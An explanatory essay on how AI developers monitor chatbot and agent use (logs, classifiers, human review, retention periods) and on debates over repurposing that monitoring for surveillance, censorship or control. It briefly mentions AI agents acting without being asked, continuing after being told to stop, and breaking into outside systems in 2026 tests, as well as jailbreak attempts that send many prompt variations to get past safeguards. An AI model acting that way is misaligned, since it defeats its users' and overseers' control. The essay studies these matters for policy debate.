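# Repurposing AI safety monitoring for surveillance, censorship or control

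## What AI safety monitoring records and how it could be repurposed

AI safety monitoring is the logging, automated checking and human review of how people use AI systems and how those systems behave, done to prevent harm. OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini) all do it. Their software and staff look for users who threaten violence, upload child sexual abuse material or want help with fraud or a cyberattack. OpenAI and Anthropic also monitor AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to act on someone's behalf, for example by reading files or sending messages, because agents sometimes do things nobody asked them to do.

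A developer has to look through ordinary conversations to find the few dangerous ones. In its privacy policy for the European Union, OpenAI lists the prevention of fraud, illegal activity and misuse among its reasons for using personal data, "including by monitoring any Content submitted or exchanged on our platforms". A system that monitors this broadly could be repurposed, meaning used for a purpose other than the one its owner built and justified it for. For example, a system meant to find bomb-makers could be used to find strike organisers. Repurposing does not imply bad faith, since an engineer who opens an abuse log to trace a software fault has also repurposed it.

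### The parts of a monitoring system

AI safety monitoring depends on logs, which are stored records of what users or AI agents wrote or did. OpenAI keeps "abuse monitoring logs" for its API, the interface many businesses use to send requests from their own software to its models. These logs may hold prompts, responses and the scores that automated checks gave them. Consumer records can include much more. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* lists uploaded files, general location and device identifiers and, for the mobile apps, call and message logs, contacts and screen content. Some of that information is about people who have never used Gemini.

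Software reads the logs, or the live traffic, before any person does. A classifier is a model that reads a text, image or action and scores whether it falls in a given category, such as "threat of violence". The monitoring policy is the set of written rules for what a classifier or a reviewer should flag. Two older tools need no judgement, because they only check for matches against a list. A blocklist is a list of forbidden items. Anthropic and its outside search provider block certain web addresses, according to Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026). Hash matching turns an uploaded file into a short digital fingerprint and compares it with the fingerprints of known illegal files. Anthropic uses it against child sexual abuse material and reported 613 pieces of content to NCMEC, the American clearing house for such reports, in the first half of 2025. Hash matching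 finds only what somebody has already catalogued. Whoever supplies the catalogue has power over what gets flagged, because nobody can tell from a fingerprint alone what the original picture showed.

A match or a high score produces a flag, which sends a conversation or an account to further review. A human reviewer may then look at one exchange, or may open an account-level investigation, which examines what one account or a linked group of accounts did over time. Anthropic's tool Clio shows how little can separate statistics from investigation. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* describes two versions of it. Researchers use one that removes private details and reports only broad patterns across many users. Safety staff use another, whose results a small number of authorised employees can trace back to individual accounts.

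Enforcement is the action a developer then takes against a user. OpenAI says it usually warns the user or blocks the reply, and that it bans users for "egregious behavior" in very limited circumstances. A developer may also make a referral, which means choosing to pass information about a user to the authorities. In compelled disclosure, by contrast, a court or agency orders the developer to hand over records.

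Monitors on AI agents use the same parts, but they examine the actions an agent took alongside the instructions it had. OpenAI says such a monitor should catch, for example, an agent that keeps acting after its user has told it to stop.

### One conversation, stage by stage

A hypothetical user, Tomas, has lost his job at a warehouse. Over three evenings he writes to ChatGPT about the manager who dismissed him. He asks about the law on unfair dismissal, mentions that he is not sleeping, and asks when shifts usually change over. On the third evening he writes that the manager "won't be laughing on Friday". This could mean either that he plans to hurt the manager that day or that he plans to serve him with a legal claim.

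OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, published on 28 April 2026, describes how Tomas's messages would be processed. OpenAI first runs automated detection on both what users write and how they behave, using classifiers, hash matching, blocklists and reasoning models (language models that work through a problem in steps before they answer). The company argues for looking beyond single messages because one message can seem harmless when the pattern across a long conversation, or several, does not. At this stage nobody at OpenAI has read the chats. They are stored in Tomas's account, as they would have been anyway, and the new record is a score or a flag.

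A classifier can miss real threats or raise false alarms, and false alarms are more common than most people expect. Suppose, hypothetically, that one conversation in a million comes from someone about to commit violence, and that a classifier catches every such conversation but wrongly flags one in a thousand innocent ones. In a million conversations, it will flag one dangerous person and about a thousand harmless ones. These false alarms are the best reason to have human reviewers, but they also mean that reviewers will spend most of their time reading the conversations of people who have done nothing wrong.

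The next step is contextual human review. Trained staff read the flagged exchange, the conversation around it and "any relevant patterns of behavior over time". OpenAI says this is needed because automated systems can detect a signal without identifying the intent behind it. Tomas's case supports this, since only the questions about unfair dismissal make the innocent reading likely. But the reviewer who reads those questions also learns that he is not sleeping. OpenAI tells consumers that its authorised personnel and outside service providers may access conversations for four reasons: investigating abuse or a security incident, user support and troubleshooting, legal matters, and improving models unless the user has opted out. It also logs each access. A reviewer may still take a joke or an idiom literally, or look at more than the case requires.

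The reviewer can dismiss the flag or give it low priority, and most people in Tomas's position presumably face no further action and never learn they were flagged. It is less clear what happens to the record, because OpenAI's retention page lists no separate period for flags or for the chats behind them. Since reviewers weigh patterns over time, a dismissed flag that is kept could make the next one look worse.

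If the reviewer finds a serious violation, OpenAI bans the user. It may disable the account, ban the person's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones, which requires keeping something that identifies them. One example is a phone number. OpenAI promises in its consumer help pages to remove the number 30 days after a user deletes an account, but the promise doesn't cover accounts it had disabled for a violation. The likely error at this stage is wrongly linking a banned user to someone else who shares their phone or computer.

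Tomas can appeal. OpenAI says in *Transparency & content moderation* (updated 4 May 2026) that it will reverse the action if an appeal succeeds, but only that it "may" notify the user with details and reasons. It is hard to appeal a ban without knowing what prompted it. Anthropic banned 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025, received 35,000 appeals and overturned 1,000 bans. In the second half, it banned 1.45 million accounts, received 52,000 appeals and overturned 1,700 bans, according to figures that the campaign site No AI Lockout reproduces from Anthropic's own report. About 3% of appeals succeeded in each period. This could be because the system rarely errs or because its reviewers rarely change their minds, and the totals don't show which. Only about 5% of bans were appealed in the first half and under 4% in the second, which may mean that many of the accounts belonged to spammers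 with no interest in arguing.

OpenAI investigates a limited subset of cases more deeply when it sees indicators of serious real-world harm. It assesses the overall risk against structured criteria, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. Such an investigation must leave notes and a judgement about the person, and OpenAI gives no retention period for them in its April account. Someone who reads them later could mistake a guess about Tomas's state of mind for a finding.

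In the last stage, OpenAI notifies the police when conversations point to an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others", under criteria that it calls flexible. The police then hold a copy of whatever OpenAI sent, which OpenAI's deletion schedule does not cover. A successful appeal would restore Tomas's account, but an officer may already have visited him by then. OpenAI may also alert a parent whose account is linked to a teenager's if the teenager shows signs of acute distress, without showing the parent the conversation.

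### How long the records last

Tomas could delete all three evenings of chat, but the effect would depend on the company and on whether anything had flagged him. The retention periods below come from OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, the OpenAI and Google pages already mentioned, and Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* (for consumers) and *How long do you store my organization’s data?* (for businesses).

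| Service | Ordinary conversations | Flagged or reviewed conversations |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, personal accounts | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days; temporary chats, up to 30 days | No fixed period; longer than 30 days where security or legal obligations require it |
| OpenAI API | Abuse monitoring logs, up to 30 days | Longer if the law requires it, or if reasonably necessary to protect OpenAI's services or other people |
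| Claude, personal accounts | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days; up to 5 years in de-identified form if the user allows training | Text up to 2 years; safety scores up to 7 years |
| Anthropic API | Up to 30 days | Text up to 2 years; safety scores up to 7 years |
| Gemini, personal accounts | 18 months unless the user changes the setting; 72 hours with "Keep Activity" off | Up to 3 years for chats that human reviewers have read, even if the user deletes them |

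If Anthropic uses both retention periods in full, it keeps the score for five years after deleting the text. During those years, there is still a record that an automated system classified someone's conversation as a violation, but there is no text left to check the classification against. A chat's inclusion in Google's three-year copies, by contrast, doesn't imply suspicion, because Google reviews chats for quality as well as safety. Google also disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers.

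All three companies keep data longer where the law requires it. Anthropic says, for example, that a US agency may ask it to preserve a user's data for 90 days. Such a request pauses deletion but does not by itself require the company to disclose anything.

OpenAI and Anthropic offer approved business customers zero data retention, which means the developer does not store prompts and responses once it has processed them. OpenAI still keeps images that its scanner flags as possible child sexual abuse material, whatever the contract says. It also reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from a customer for particular models, with written notice, if it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. Its staff may then read what the classifiers flag.

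In 2026 AI companies and their customers bargained openly over how monitoring data is kept. From 9 June Anthropic required 30 days' data retention on its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, even for customers with zero-retention contracts. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that someone trying to break a model's safeguards may send hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping one gets through, and that a system that keeps no record of earlier requests cannot detect the pattern. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reported that customers in banking, health and law objected and that Microsoft restricted its staff's use of the models. On 19 August, OpenAI previewed a competing design in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). Automated systems look for patterns across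 stored interactions, the customer holds the storage or the encryption keys, and OpenAI receives only the category and severity of an alert. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) compared the two policies. Within two weeks Anthropic announced a similar design in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, offering to keep the monitoring data in the customer's own cloud account and send flags to the customer's staff, with no review by Anthropic employees required.

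According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, by November eligible organisations could temporarily use the Fable models with zero retention for their own internal applications while the new system rolled out. None of this affects Tomas. Anthropic told its consumer users that the June rule did not affect them because the company already kept their inputs and outputs.

### Four forms of repurposing

A system can drift from its purpose in more than one way, and a safeguard against one may not prevent another.

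A developer can retarget a safety monitoring system, which means repurposing it by changing what it looks for. The developer keeps the same classifier and logs but rewrites the monitoring policy, so that a system that flagged recruitment for terrorist groups begins to flag recruitment for a banned trade union. A limit on data retention would not prevent this, because a classifier can read live traffic without storing it.

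Someone new can start using the data. In 2025, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chats in a lawsuit that The New York Times had brought against it. VentureBeat reported that the company had therefore been keeping deleted and temporary chats, which angered users who thought they were gone. Chats that OpenAI had promised to erase became potential evidence in a lawsuit that did not involve the users who wrote them. This required no change to a classifier or policy, because the records already existed and someone with legal power wanted them.

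A company can use data it already holds for a new purpose. Anthropic provides a mild example in a version of its *Privacy Policy*. It promises not to train its models on users' conversations, except those flagged for safety review, which it may use to train models for its trust and safety team. Anthropic disclosed this in advance and the new use is close to the old one, so many people would not object. European data protection lawyers would test it against purpose limitation, the rule that data collected for one purpose may not be used for an incompatible one, and would disagree about whether the new use is incompatible. A developer would breach the rule more clearly if it mined its abuse logs to find out which customers were building rival products.

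The threshold for action can also fall, so that less evidence is needed even though the target, user and purpose stay the same. An operator might send conversations to review at a score of 0.6 instead of 0.9, or a referral team might stop requiring a named victim. This form of repurposing is probably the hardest for outsiders to detect, because the published rules can stay exactly the same. It is also the most likely to begin with a good reason, such as a killing that a stricter reading of the logs might have prevented.

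The gradual growth of a system's uses beyond its original purpose is usually called function creep. Each change is a small step from the last, and the process can happen without any single decision that anyone could have opposed.

### Surveillance, censorship and control

Surveillance, censorship and control are different harms, though critics of monitoring often mention them together. Surveillance is collecting information about people to learn what they do or think. Censorship is suppressing speech or access to information. Control is the power to steer what people do, by punishing them or by making something they need depend on their conduct, as when a firm cuts a critic off from a tool he uses for work. Surveillance and censorship can occur separately, since a system can keep a log that nobody acts on, and a classifier can block every question about a banned party without storing anything.

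Anthropic states that its zero-retention option for the Fable models changes only the storage and review of data, and that its usage policy, real-time classifiers and enforcement systems still apply to all traffic. Zero retention therefore gives customers good protection against an incriminating record, but no added protection against new rules about what they may ask.

Safety monitoring can also be confused with the use of AI for surveillance. Safety monitoring covers the people who use a model. When a police force runs a language model over thousands of social media posts to pick out likely protesters, the police are the users, and the people they watch may never have touched the model. The two problems need different remedies. A developer can forbid police to use its model this way and would discover violations through its safety monitoring, but the ban would not protect the developer's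 own logs from a court order. The two still overlap in places, since developers now use language models to do the monitoring, as OpenAI's list of detection tools shows. The record of an agent that has worked through someone's inbox also contains emails from everyone who wrote to them, so monitoring a user can mean reading the emails of people who are not users.

There are three main views of how dangerous this is. Some people think developers need to monitor because the harms are real and some of them show up only in logs. Others think safety monitoring builds the tools of control whatever its builders intend, and that someone will eventually use them. A third group thinks law and engineering can hold monitoring to its purpose. They rely on purpose limitation and on techniques such as differential privacy and trusted execution environments. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee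 that a published result changes very little whether or not it includes one person's data. Trusted execution environments are protected areas of a processor that run code which even the machine's operator should not be able to read, or to alter without being noticed.

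## The case for monitoring AI use

Defenders of safety monitoring point out that police mostly deal with crimes after they happen. That works tolerably for burglary, where the police may catch the burglar and the victim can claim on insurance, but it would not work for an engineered pandemic. Defenders conclude that someone has to watch for preparations, some of which may now take place in conversations with an AI system. They can admit that somebody might repurpose the monitoring and still think the risk worth taking.

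### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the most far-reaching version of this argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn and never being able to put one back, because people cannot un-invent things. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks only luck has spared humanity from drawing one.

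Bostrom's main example is the atomic bomb. A bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make, and only nine states have nuclear weapons. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, a piece of glass and a metal object had been enough to make one. The physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, could hardly have kept the secret, since he would have had to explain the danger to his colleagues to persuade them not to publish. If the government had banned nuclear physics, the expelled students would have wondered why, and some would have worked it out. Governments could not have confiscated all the glass and batteries. Bostrom expects that extortionists, nihilists and curious people would have destroyed many cities. In what he calls the optimistic scenario, the survivors would have lived with paid informants,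 police raids and continuous digital monitoring.

Bostrom's hypothesis is that at some level of technology, the devastation of civilisation becomes extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from breaking the law, even when more than 99% of the population strongly disapproves of the act. No institution can reliably solve global coordination problems. Human motives also vary so much that a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them. He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade.

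Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this residual and cannot be deterred. In a world of eight billion, that is more than 8,000 people. He suggests that changing enough minds to halve the residual might cut the risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how many attackers a new weapon would need. That leaves preventive policing, in which states monitor their citizens closely enough to intercept anyone who starts preparing an act of mass destruction.

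To show how far monitoring could go, Bostrom imagines a "freedom tag" that everyone must wear around the neck. The Orwellian name is deliberate. The tag uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI classifies what the wearer is doing. If something looks suspicious, a "freedom officer" watches the feed and may ask the wearer to explain, or send a drone or the police. Bostrom calculates that at an illustrative US$140 or so per person per year, monitoring everyone on Earth would cost less than 1% of world GDP. He does not predict when the cost would fall that far. OpenAI described much the same sequence of automated detection, human review and intervention in April 2026, but people can choose not to use ChatGPT, whereas the tag is compulsory and records nearly everything.

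Bostrom also argues that waiting for a clear danger could be fatal. A state would need years to build such a system, but a newly published discovery might leave it only hours or days to act. It could therefore build the system in advance and leave most of it switched off. He admits that this would create the machinery for "turnkey totalitarianism", which is a risk even if nobody intends to use it that way. He warns that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone else. He suggests requiring several independent parties to give permission before the system can operate. He adds that starting the project carefully in calm times might prevent a worse one from being started in a panic.

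Bostrom does not conclude that the world should build any of this. He leaves open whether his hypothesis is true and does not judge the overall balance of arguments. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubted that technology is making the world more vulnerable to "easy nukes" scenarios and worried about relying too much on governance.

Some of Bostrom's narrower proposals are closer to what AI companies do. He suggests that governments could have a few closely monitored providers make DNA to order, instead of letting anyone buy a DNA synthesis machine. Companies like OpenAI already offer their most capable models this way. Customers send requests to the company's computers rather than running the model on their own, so the company can see what they ask for.

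### What tests before release miss

AI developers make a more modest argument that does not depend on black balls. They test models before release, partly through red teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. Such tests rely on testers knowing in advance what to look for, as Anthropic notes in introducing its tool Clio.

Anthropic met this problem in October 2024, when it released a version of Claude that could operate a computer. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks Claude to click a button on a website. The user might be testing the site or running a click farm, which cheats advertisers with fake clicks. A classifier that scores each request separately cannot distinguish the two, because the individual clicks look the same.

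They had a language model summarise each interaction and then summarise the summaries, usually for one user at a time. The resulting report describes the user's activity, rates the potential harm and cites specific interactions, which human reviewers check before they act. When staff compared a sample of the first-stage summaries with the originals, they judged 96% accurate enough and 98% complete enough to decide whether the use was harmful. The system also flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which its instructions had not specifically mentioned. This is good evidence for monitoring after release, but it also means that outsiders could not learn everything the system flags by reading its instructions.

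Some misuse shows up only across accounts, not in any single conversation. *Clio* (2024) reports that Anthropic used its monitoring tool, also called Clio, to find coordinated misuse, including a network of automated accounts that the company then banned. Anthropic also uses the tool to look for problems nobody has predicted, especially when new capabilities launch and before major world events. Developers can apply the same reasoning to AI agents, some of which broke into outside organisations' systems during tests in 2026.

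More capable models also make each missed case more dangerous. In Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025), Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that "99% or even one in 100,000 performance" would not be enough. He wanted near perfection, with human monitors quickly catching whatever automated detection missed. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* describes monitors that run on every product with a frontier model, block responses that look unsafe and trigger an automated review, then a human one if needed. The company also said it was not "acceptable to wait and see whether a bio threat event occurs", according to BABL AI's *OpenAI Unveils New Safeguards as AI Nears ‘High’ Capability Threshold in Biology*. Bostrom makes the same argument about timing on a larger scale. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit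 that works on nuclear and biological threats, called OpenAI's approach commendable in *Risky Business*. That approach includes contacting the police in extreme cases.

Monitoring may also let developers give people more access to AI. A security engineer and a criminal can ask the same question about a software flaw, and a developer that cannot see what either does next has to help both or refuse both. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity Action Plan* proposes "controlled acceleration", giving trusted defenders advanced tools quickly while keeping the ability to monitor and intervene. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* makes a similar case for biology. OpenAI sells this access, so it has a commercial interest in the argument, but the engineer would still be worse off if OpenAI refused everyone.

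*Balancing Safety and Privacy* (de Mello Barreto, 2025), a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, defends monitoring that is limited to catastrophic misuse. Researchers have repeatedly "jailbroken" models with prompts that get past the built-in refusals, so developers need to notice misuse early and stop the person responsible. Because a user banned by one company can move to another, de Mello Barreto also wants a central system for reporting incidents. The American precedent is the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, which requires banks to keep records of transactions and report some of them. The Supreme Court upheld it in 1974, in part because the government still needed legal process to get the records. De Mello Barreto suggests that an AI version could scan only for predefined signs of catastrophic risk, delete the data after a set period and bar the police from using the data for anything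 else.

### Whether repressive states need the logs

Defenders of monitoring can argue that a repressive government does not need to seize or imitate these systems, as critics fear, because it has other ways to watch and control its people. It can already obtain phone records, bank transactions and location data. It can also ban foreign chatbots, and a rich state can build its own and read whatever its citizens type. Ending OpenAI's monitoring would therefore do little to protect dissidents in a police state, and it would greatly reduce the risk of being caught for people trying to build weapons with ChatGPT.

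This reply is strong where a dictatorship already controls the banks and the telephone network, but weaker where conversations contain something the other records lack. A phone record may show that a civil servant called a journalist, but a chat may show her deciding what to tell him. De Mello Barreto, who supports some monitoring, acknowledges that AI interactions "can directly expose intimate thoughts and personal relationships" in a way bank records do not. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 government requests for content in the first half of 2026, along with 620 for other data and 28 emergency requests. The agencies that asked for content evidently wanted more than their other sources gave them, though these numbers are small for a service as large as ChatGPT and don't indicate repression.

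The reply also depends on a state's power to repress staying fixed, and AI may increase it. A secret police force can record far more phone calls than its officers can listen to, but an AI system could process them all. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, counts AI-enabled totalitarianism among the main dangers of the technology, alongside the misuse of biological and cyber weapons by small groups. Anthropic monitors its users, so he evidently takes both dangers seriously. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports that he lists AI-powered mass surveillance among four technologies that autocracies could use to oppress their citizens. Defenders of monitoring could respond that if AI can make sense of every phone call, chat logs add less. That may be true of a state that already has the calls, but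 a democracy that restricts wiretapping may not have them. A company that wants to punish a critic has no access to his bank records but does have its own chat logs. The reply is therefore stronger for dictatorships than for the democracies where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based.

### The premises that matter most

Bostrom's argument requires a weapon so easy to make that a few thousand people could devastate civilisation, and it is uncertain whether AI will provide one. In February 2025, Sumers and colleagues reported that the worst real misuse they had seen of Claude's computer use, apart from known testers, was a small amount of advertising spam. That finding concerned an early product, so it is weak evidence about later models. The absence of a catastrophe does not show that the world is safe either, because it could also be due to luck.

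Monitoring also misses anyone who downloads a model and runs it on a private computer, because they send nothing to the developer. De Mello Barreto warns that companies might move to local models, or to encryption that lets a computer process data without decrypting it. Monitoring hosted models therefore helps most while only those models have the most dangerous capabilities. Supporters of monitoring can still argue, as Bostrom does about dangerous technologies in general, that a delay gives society time to prepare other defences.

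Heidecke's demand for near perfection conflicts with restraint in monitoring. Even if a classifier wrongly flagged only one harmless message in 100,000, a service that handled a billion a day would raise 10,000 false alarms daily. If the developer lowers the threshold for flagging to miss fewer real threats, reviewers will read even more innocent people's conversations. The worse the feared harm is, the easier it becomes to justify lowering the threshold, and the harder it becomes to defend limits on monitoring in an emergency. Bostrom thinks that after "easy nukes" had destroyed a few great cities, the public would probably support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter.

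Finally, defenders of monitoring have to show that less intrusive measures would not be enough. A classifier can block instructions for making a pathogen without storing the conversation, and DNA suppliers can screen orders. The case for logs and human reviewers depends on dangers that can be seen only across several messages or accounts. Anthropic has shown that such patterns exist for spam and coordinated abuse. It also describes people sending hundreds of variations of a prompt to break a model's safeguards, which would create a pattern regardless of their goal. For biological weapons, the argument rests mainly on how much harm they could cause.

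### From mass-casualty weapons to lesser harms

Bostrom's argument covers much less than AI companies monitor. He says it supports only the power to suppress acts that a very large supermajority strongly disapproves of. Where harm builds up gradually from many people's actions, as with pollution, he thinks the authorities can usually punish offenders afterwards and tolerate a few who escape. Most spam and small-scale fraud are closer to this kind of harm than to his "easy nukes" scenario.

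OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) focuses on "severe harm" from three areas of capability, one of which is biology and chemistry. But the usage policies that OpenAI enforces through monitoring also cover harassment, property destruction and "illicit activity". What counts as illicit depends on which country's law applies, and in some countries it is a crime to insult the head of state.

Child sexual abuse is a difficult case for anyone who wants to limit monitoring to catastrophes. It does not threaten civilisation, but almost everyone condemns it, and punishment afterwards cannot undo the harm to the child. OpenAI (2026) says in its public policy agenda that companies should use safeguards including "continuous monitoring" to interrupt exploitation before harm occurs. The company made 126,597 reports to NCMEC in the first half of 2026. Reports are not convictions, and the total does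 not show how many children they protected, but developers already encounter this problem often. The argument for monitoring here depends on comparing the harm prevented with the loss of privacy, without speculation about future weapons, and many people would find that comparison easy.

De Mello Barreto's proposal would let the police use data collected to prevent catastrophes only for that purpose, even if the data happened to reveal other harms. That rule would be hard to keep. If a reviewer looking for bioweapons found someone planning a shooting like the one in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in 2026, few people would want the reviewer to stay silent. Once a developer makes an exception for murder, it will face requests to make one for kidnapping, then for drug dealing, and each will be easy to grant because the logs and the reviewers are already there.

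## The case that safety monitoring builds tools of control

Critics of safety monitoring think that once the logs and reviewers exist, we should expect exceptions for murder, then kidnapping, then drug dealing. Their argument doesn't require OpenAI or Anthropic to mean any harm. If a company can read millions of conversations and act on what it finds, other people will want that ability, and they will not be bound by the company's good reasons for building it.

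### Ball and Hackemann's thesis

Sarah Ball, a doctoral researcher at LMU Munich, and the political scientist Phil Hackemann make a version of this argument in *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026). The paper won an award at the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main conferences. Alignment is the work of making AI systems behave in line with human intentions and values, and Ball and Hackemann point out that this definition leaves open whose. A developer can train a model to refuse to explain how to build a bomb, and a government can have it trained the same way to refuse to discuss a massacre. Whoever defines the values decides whether the methods protect people or oppress them. In LMU's *The other side of AI safety* (2026), Hackemann says that whatever keeps an AI system safe can also "turn it into a censor".

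If that is right, better safeguards also make better censorship. People can get past a censor's list of forbidden words with nicknames and misspellings, and the list blocks so many harmless messages that everyone notices it. A classifier that recognises meaning corrects both faults, whether a developer uses it to find nerve-agent recipes or a censor uses it to find dissent. Work against jailbreaks has the same double effect, because closing the last jailbreak would shut out dissidents too. Ball and Hackemann describe the view, which they don't adopt, that jailbreaks are a "freedom insurance" because they let people in repressive countries get answers that their government has forbidden.

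Ball and Hackemann write about what models tell people, so the harms they discuss are censorship and manipulation. By manipulation they mean influencing people to one's own advantage, often without their knowledge. They say little about surveillance. But the tools they examine include safety classifiers, along with training-data filtering and training itself. Developers use classifiers to monitor users as well as to block answers, so a classifier that can block every question about a strike can also be used to list everyone who asked one.

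Since every safeguard suppresses something, Ball and Hackemann need a way to tell misuse from ordinary use. They accept that societies disagree about where free speech ends and punishable hate speech begins, and they leave such cases open. They count a use as misuse, even on the strictest definition, if it meets either of two conditions:

- It violates internationally recognised human rights, including the freedoms of expression and thought and access to information in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.
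- It serves the private interests of a few powerful actors at the expense of billions of users who cannot see the decisions or do anything about them.

A government that required a developer to flag everyone who asked about a banned trade union would meet the first condition. The second is vaguer, because every company serves private interests and Ball and Hackemann do not say how much users must lose before this becomes misuse. Their point about users who can neither see nor contest a decision is easier to apply. For example, ChatGPT's users cannot inspect the detailed rules OpenAI uses to flag them.

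Ball and Hackemann name two kinds of actor who could misuse alignment at scale. States rarely build the leading models, but they can pass laws that bind the companies that do, and they can stretch the legal meaning of "harmful content", perhaps by citing national security. Model providers have more direct control, because they choose the training data, the methods and the rules. Ball and Hackemann mostly leave aside the smaller firms, with less money and reach, that adapt other companies' models. They also say little about private litigants, who matter a good deal in the Cleanfeed case below.

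Ball and Hackemann give three reasons to worry now. First, people increasingly get information from AI. In a survey of six countries, the share using generative AI every week rose from 18% in 2024 to 34% in 2025. Second, a handful of companies, mainly American and Chinese, supply the models, so one government's demand or one owner's opinion can affect users everywhere. Third, politics has become more authoritarian. Ball and Hackemann cite research that found the average level of liberal democracy has fallen to its 1985 level, and Freedom House's finding that internet freedom has declined for 15 years in a row. The first two reasons mainly show how much damage misuse would do. Only the third bears directly on how likely misuse is, though having few suppliers also makes pressure easier to apply.

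Ball and Hackemann do not want alignment research to stop. They cite reported suicides that they attribute to missing or faulty alignment, and they expect criminals and terrorists to exploit models without safeguards. They also think alignment will matter more as AI systems act with less human oversight. Reboot's *AI alignment is censorship* is blunter. It argues that alignment is censorship and should be called that, so that people can hold the companies, and the states that influence them, to account. Ball and Hackemann's position is harder to dismiss because it grants nearly everything the defenders of monitoring say about the dangers of AI. But it offers less guidance on what to do, since someone who accepts that a tool is both necessary and dangerous still has to decide how much of it to build.

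### How a system grows without a villain

Civil-liberties lawyers have an older argument, about function creep, that does not require a malicious government or a scheming owner. A monitoring system is usually built and funded for a purpose that hardly anybody opposes. Using it for another purpose then takes only a small change, and whoever asks for that change can truthfully say that the company already does this for something else. To refuse, the company has to explain why the new purpose, such as detecting fraud, does not matter enough.

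Fear of liability can also lead AI companies to report more users to the police. OpenAI flagged the account of the person who later carried out the Tumbler Ridge shooting but decided not to tell the police. Jennifer Granick, a surveillance and cybersecurity lawyer, thought it unremarkable that OpenAI had a system to monitor for abuse, according to The Star's *AI complicates old Internet privacy risks* (2026). She expected lawyers to debate whether AI companies should be liable for users' conversations and when they must share data with the police. If a company could be sued for failing to report a user, but seldom for reporting too much, it would have a reason to lower its threshold for reporting even if no official asked it to.

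The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, calls chat logs "tempting targets for law enforcement" and says the US Constitution requires police to get a warrant for them. It also wants AI companies to resist unlawful bulk surveillance requests and publish how many government requests they receive. EFF asks lawmakers to minimise what companies collect and keep. Requiring a warrant stops officers from browsing through logs, but only storing less data protects people once an officer has a warrant.

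Civil lawsuits, as well as the police, can put pressure on AI companies to keep and hand over users' chats. One such lawsuit forced OpenAI to keep chats that users had deleted. Noble (2025), writing for EFF in *Copyright Cases Should Not Threaten Chatbot Users’ Privacy*, argued that the order was badly misguided because it stopped users from deleting their own data. In December 2025 a federal court in Manhattan ordered OpenAI to give opposing counsel 20 million ChatGPT conversations, and within three months the demand had grown, according to *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything*. Safety was only one of several reasons OpenAI kept those conversations, so the case is stronger evidence about stored chats in general than about safety monitoring.

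### Chilling effects

A chilling effect occurs when people avoid lawful speech or reading because they fear that someone is watching. It can do harm even if nobody repurposes the monitoring. Tomas, the dismissed warehouse worker from the earlier example, might read that OpenAI sometimes calls the police and decide not to ask about unfair dismissal, or not to mention that he can't sleep. He would lose the help even though no reviewer had opened his chats.

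Edward Snowden's disclosures in June 2013 about American internet surveillance gave researchers a chance to measure how surveillance affects what people read. In *Chilling Effects* (2016), the legal scholar Jonathon Penney compared traffic to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects before and after the news broke. Views fell immediately and the longer-term trend also changed, which suggests that the effect was not just a brief scare. Critics worry about this kind of loss because reading an encyclopaedia article about terrorism is lawful.

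Traffic figures can't show why any particular reader stayed away, and the news in 2013 was about an intelligence agency. People may fear a company's classifier less, or they may fear it more, since a personal ChatGPT account holds a history of what they have asked, while most people read Wikipedia without logging in. The rapid growth in chatbot use doesn't show that people ask freely, because someone can use ChatGPT every day for recipes and code but avoid mentioning an abortion or a tax problem. A better test would compare how often people ask sensitive and ordinary questions before and after a well-publicised report to the police. Developers have the data for this, and a tool like Anthropic's Clio could count the questions.

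### Cleanfeed

Critics can point to a British system that was built for child protection and later put to commercial use. In 2004 BT, the country's largest internet provider, voluntarily adopted Cleanfeed to block images of child sexual abuse. It worked alongside the Internet Watch Foundation, a British body that combats such images online. According to the security researcher Richard Clayton, writing on the blog Light Blue Touchpaper, Cleanfeed first redirected web traffic for suspect internet addresses to a separate machine, which compared each requested page with a list and blocked the pages on it. This let BT block one page without blocking everything else at the same address.

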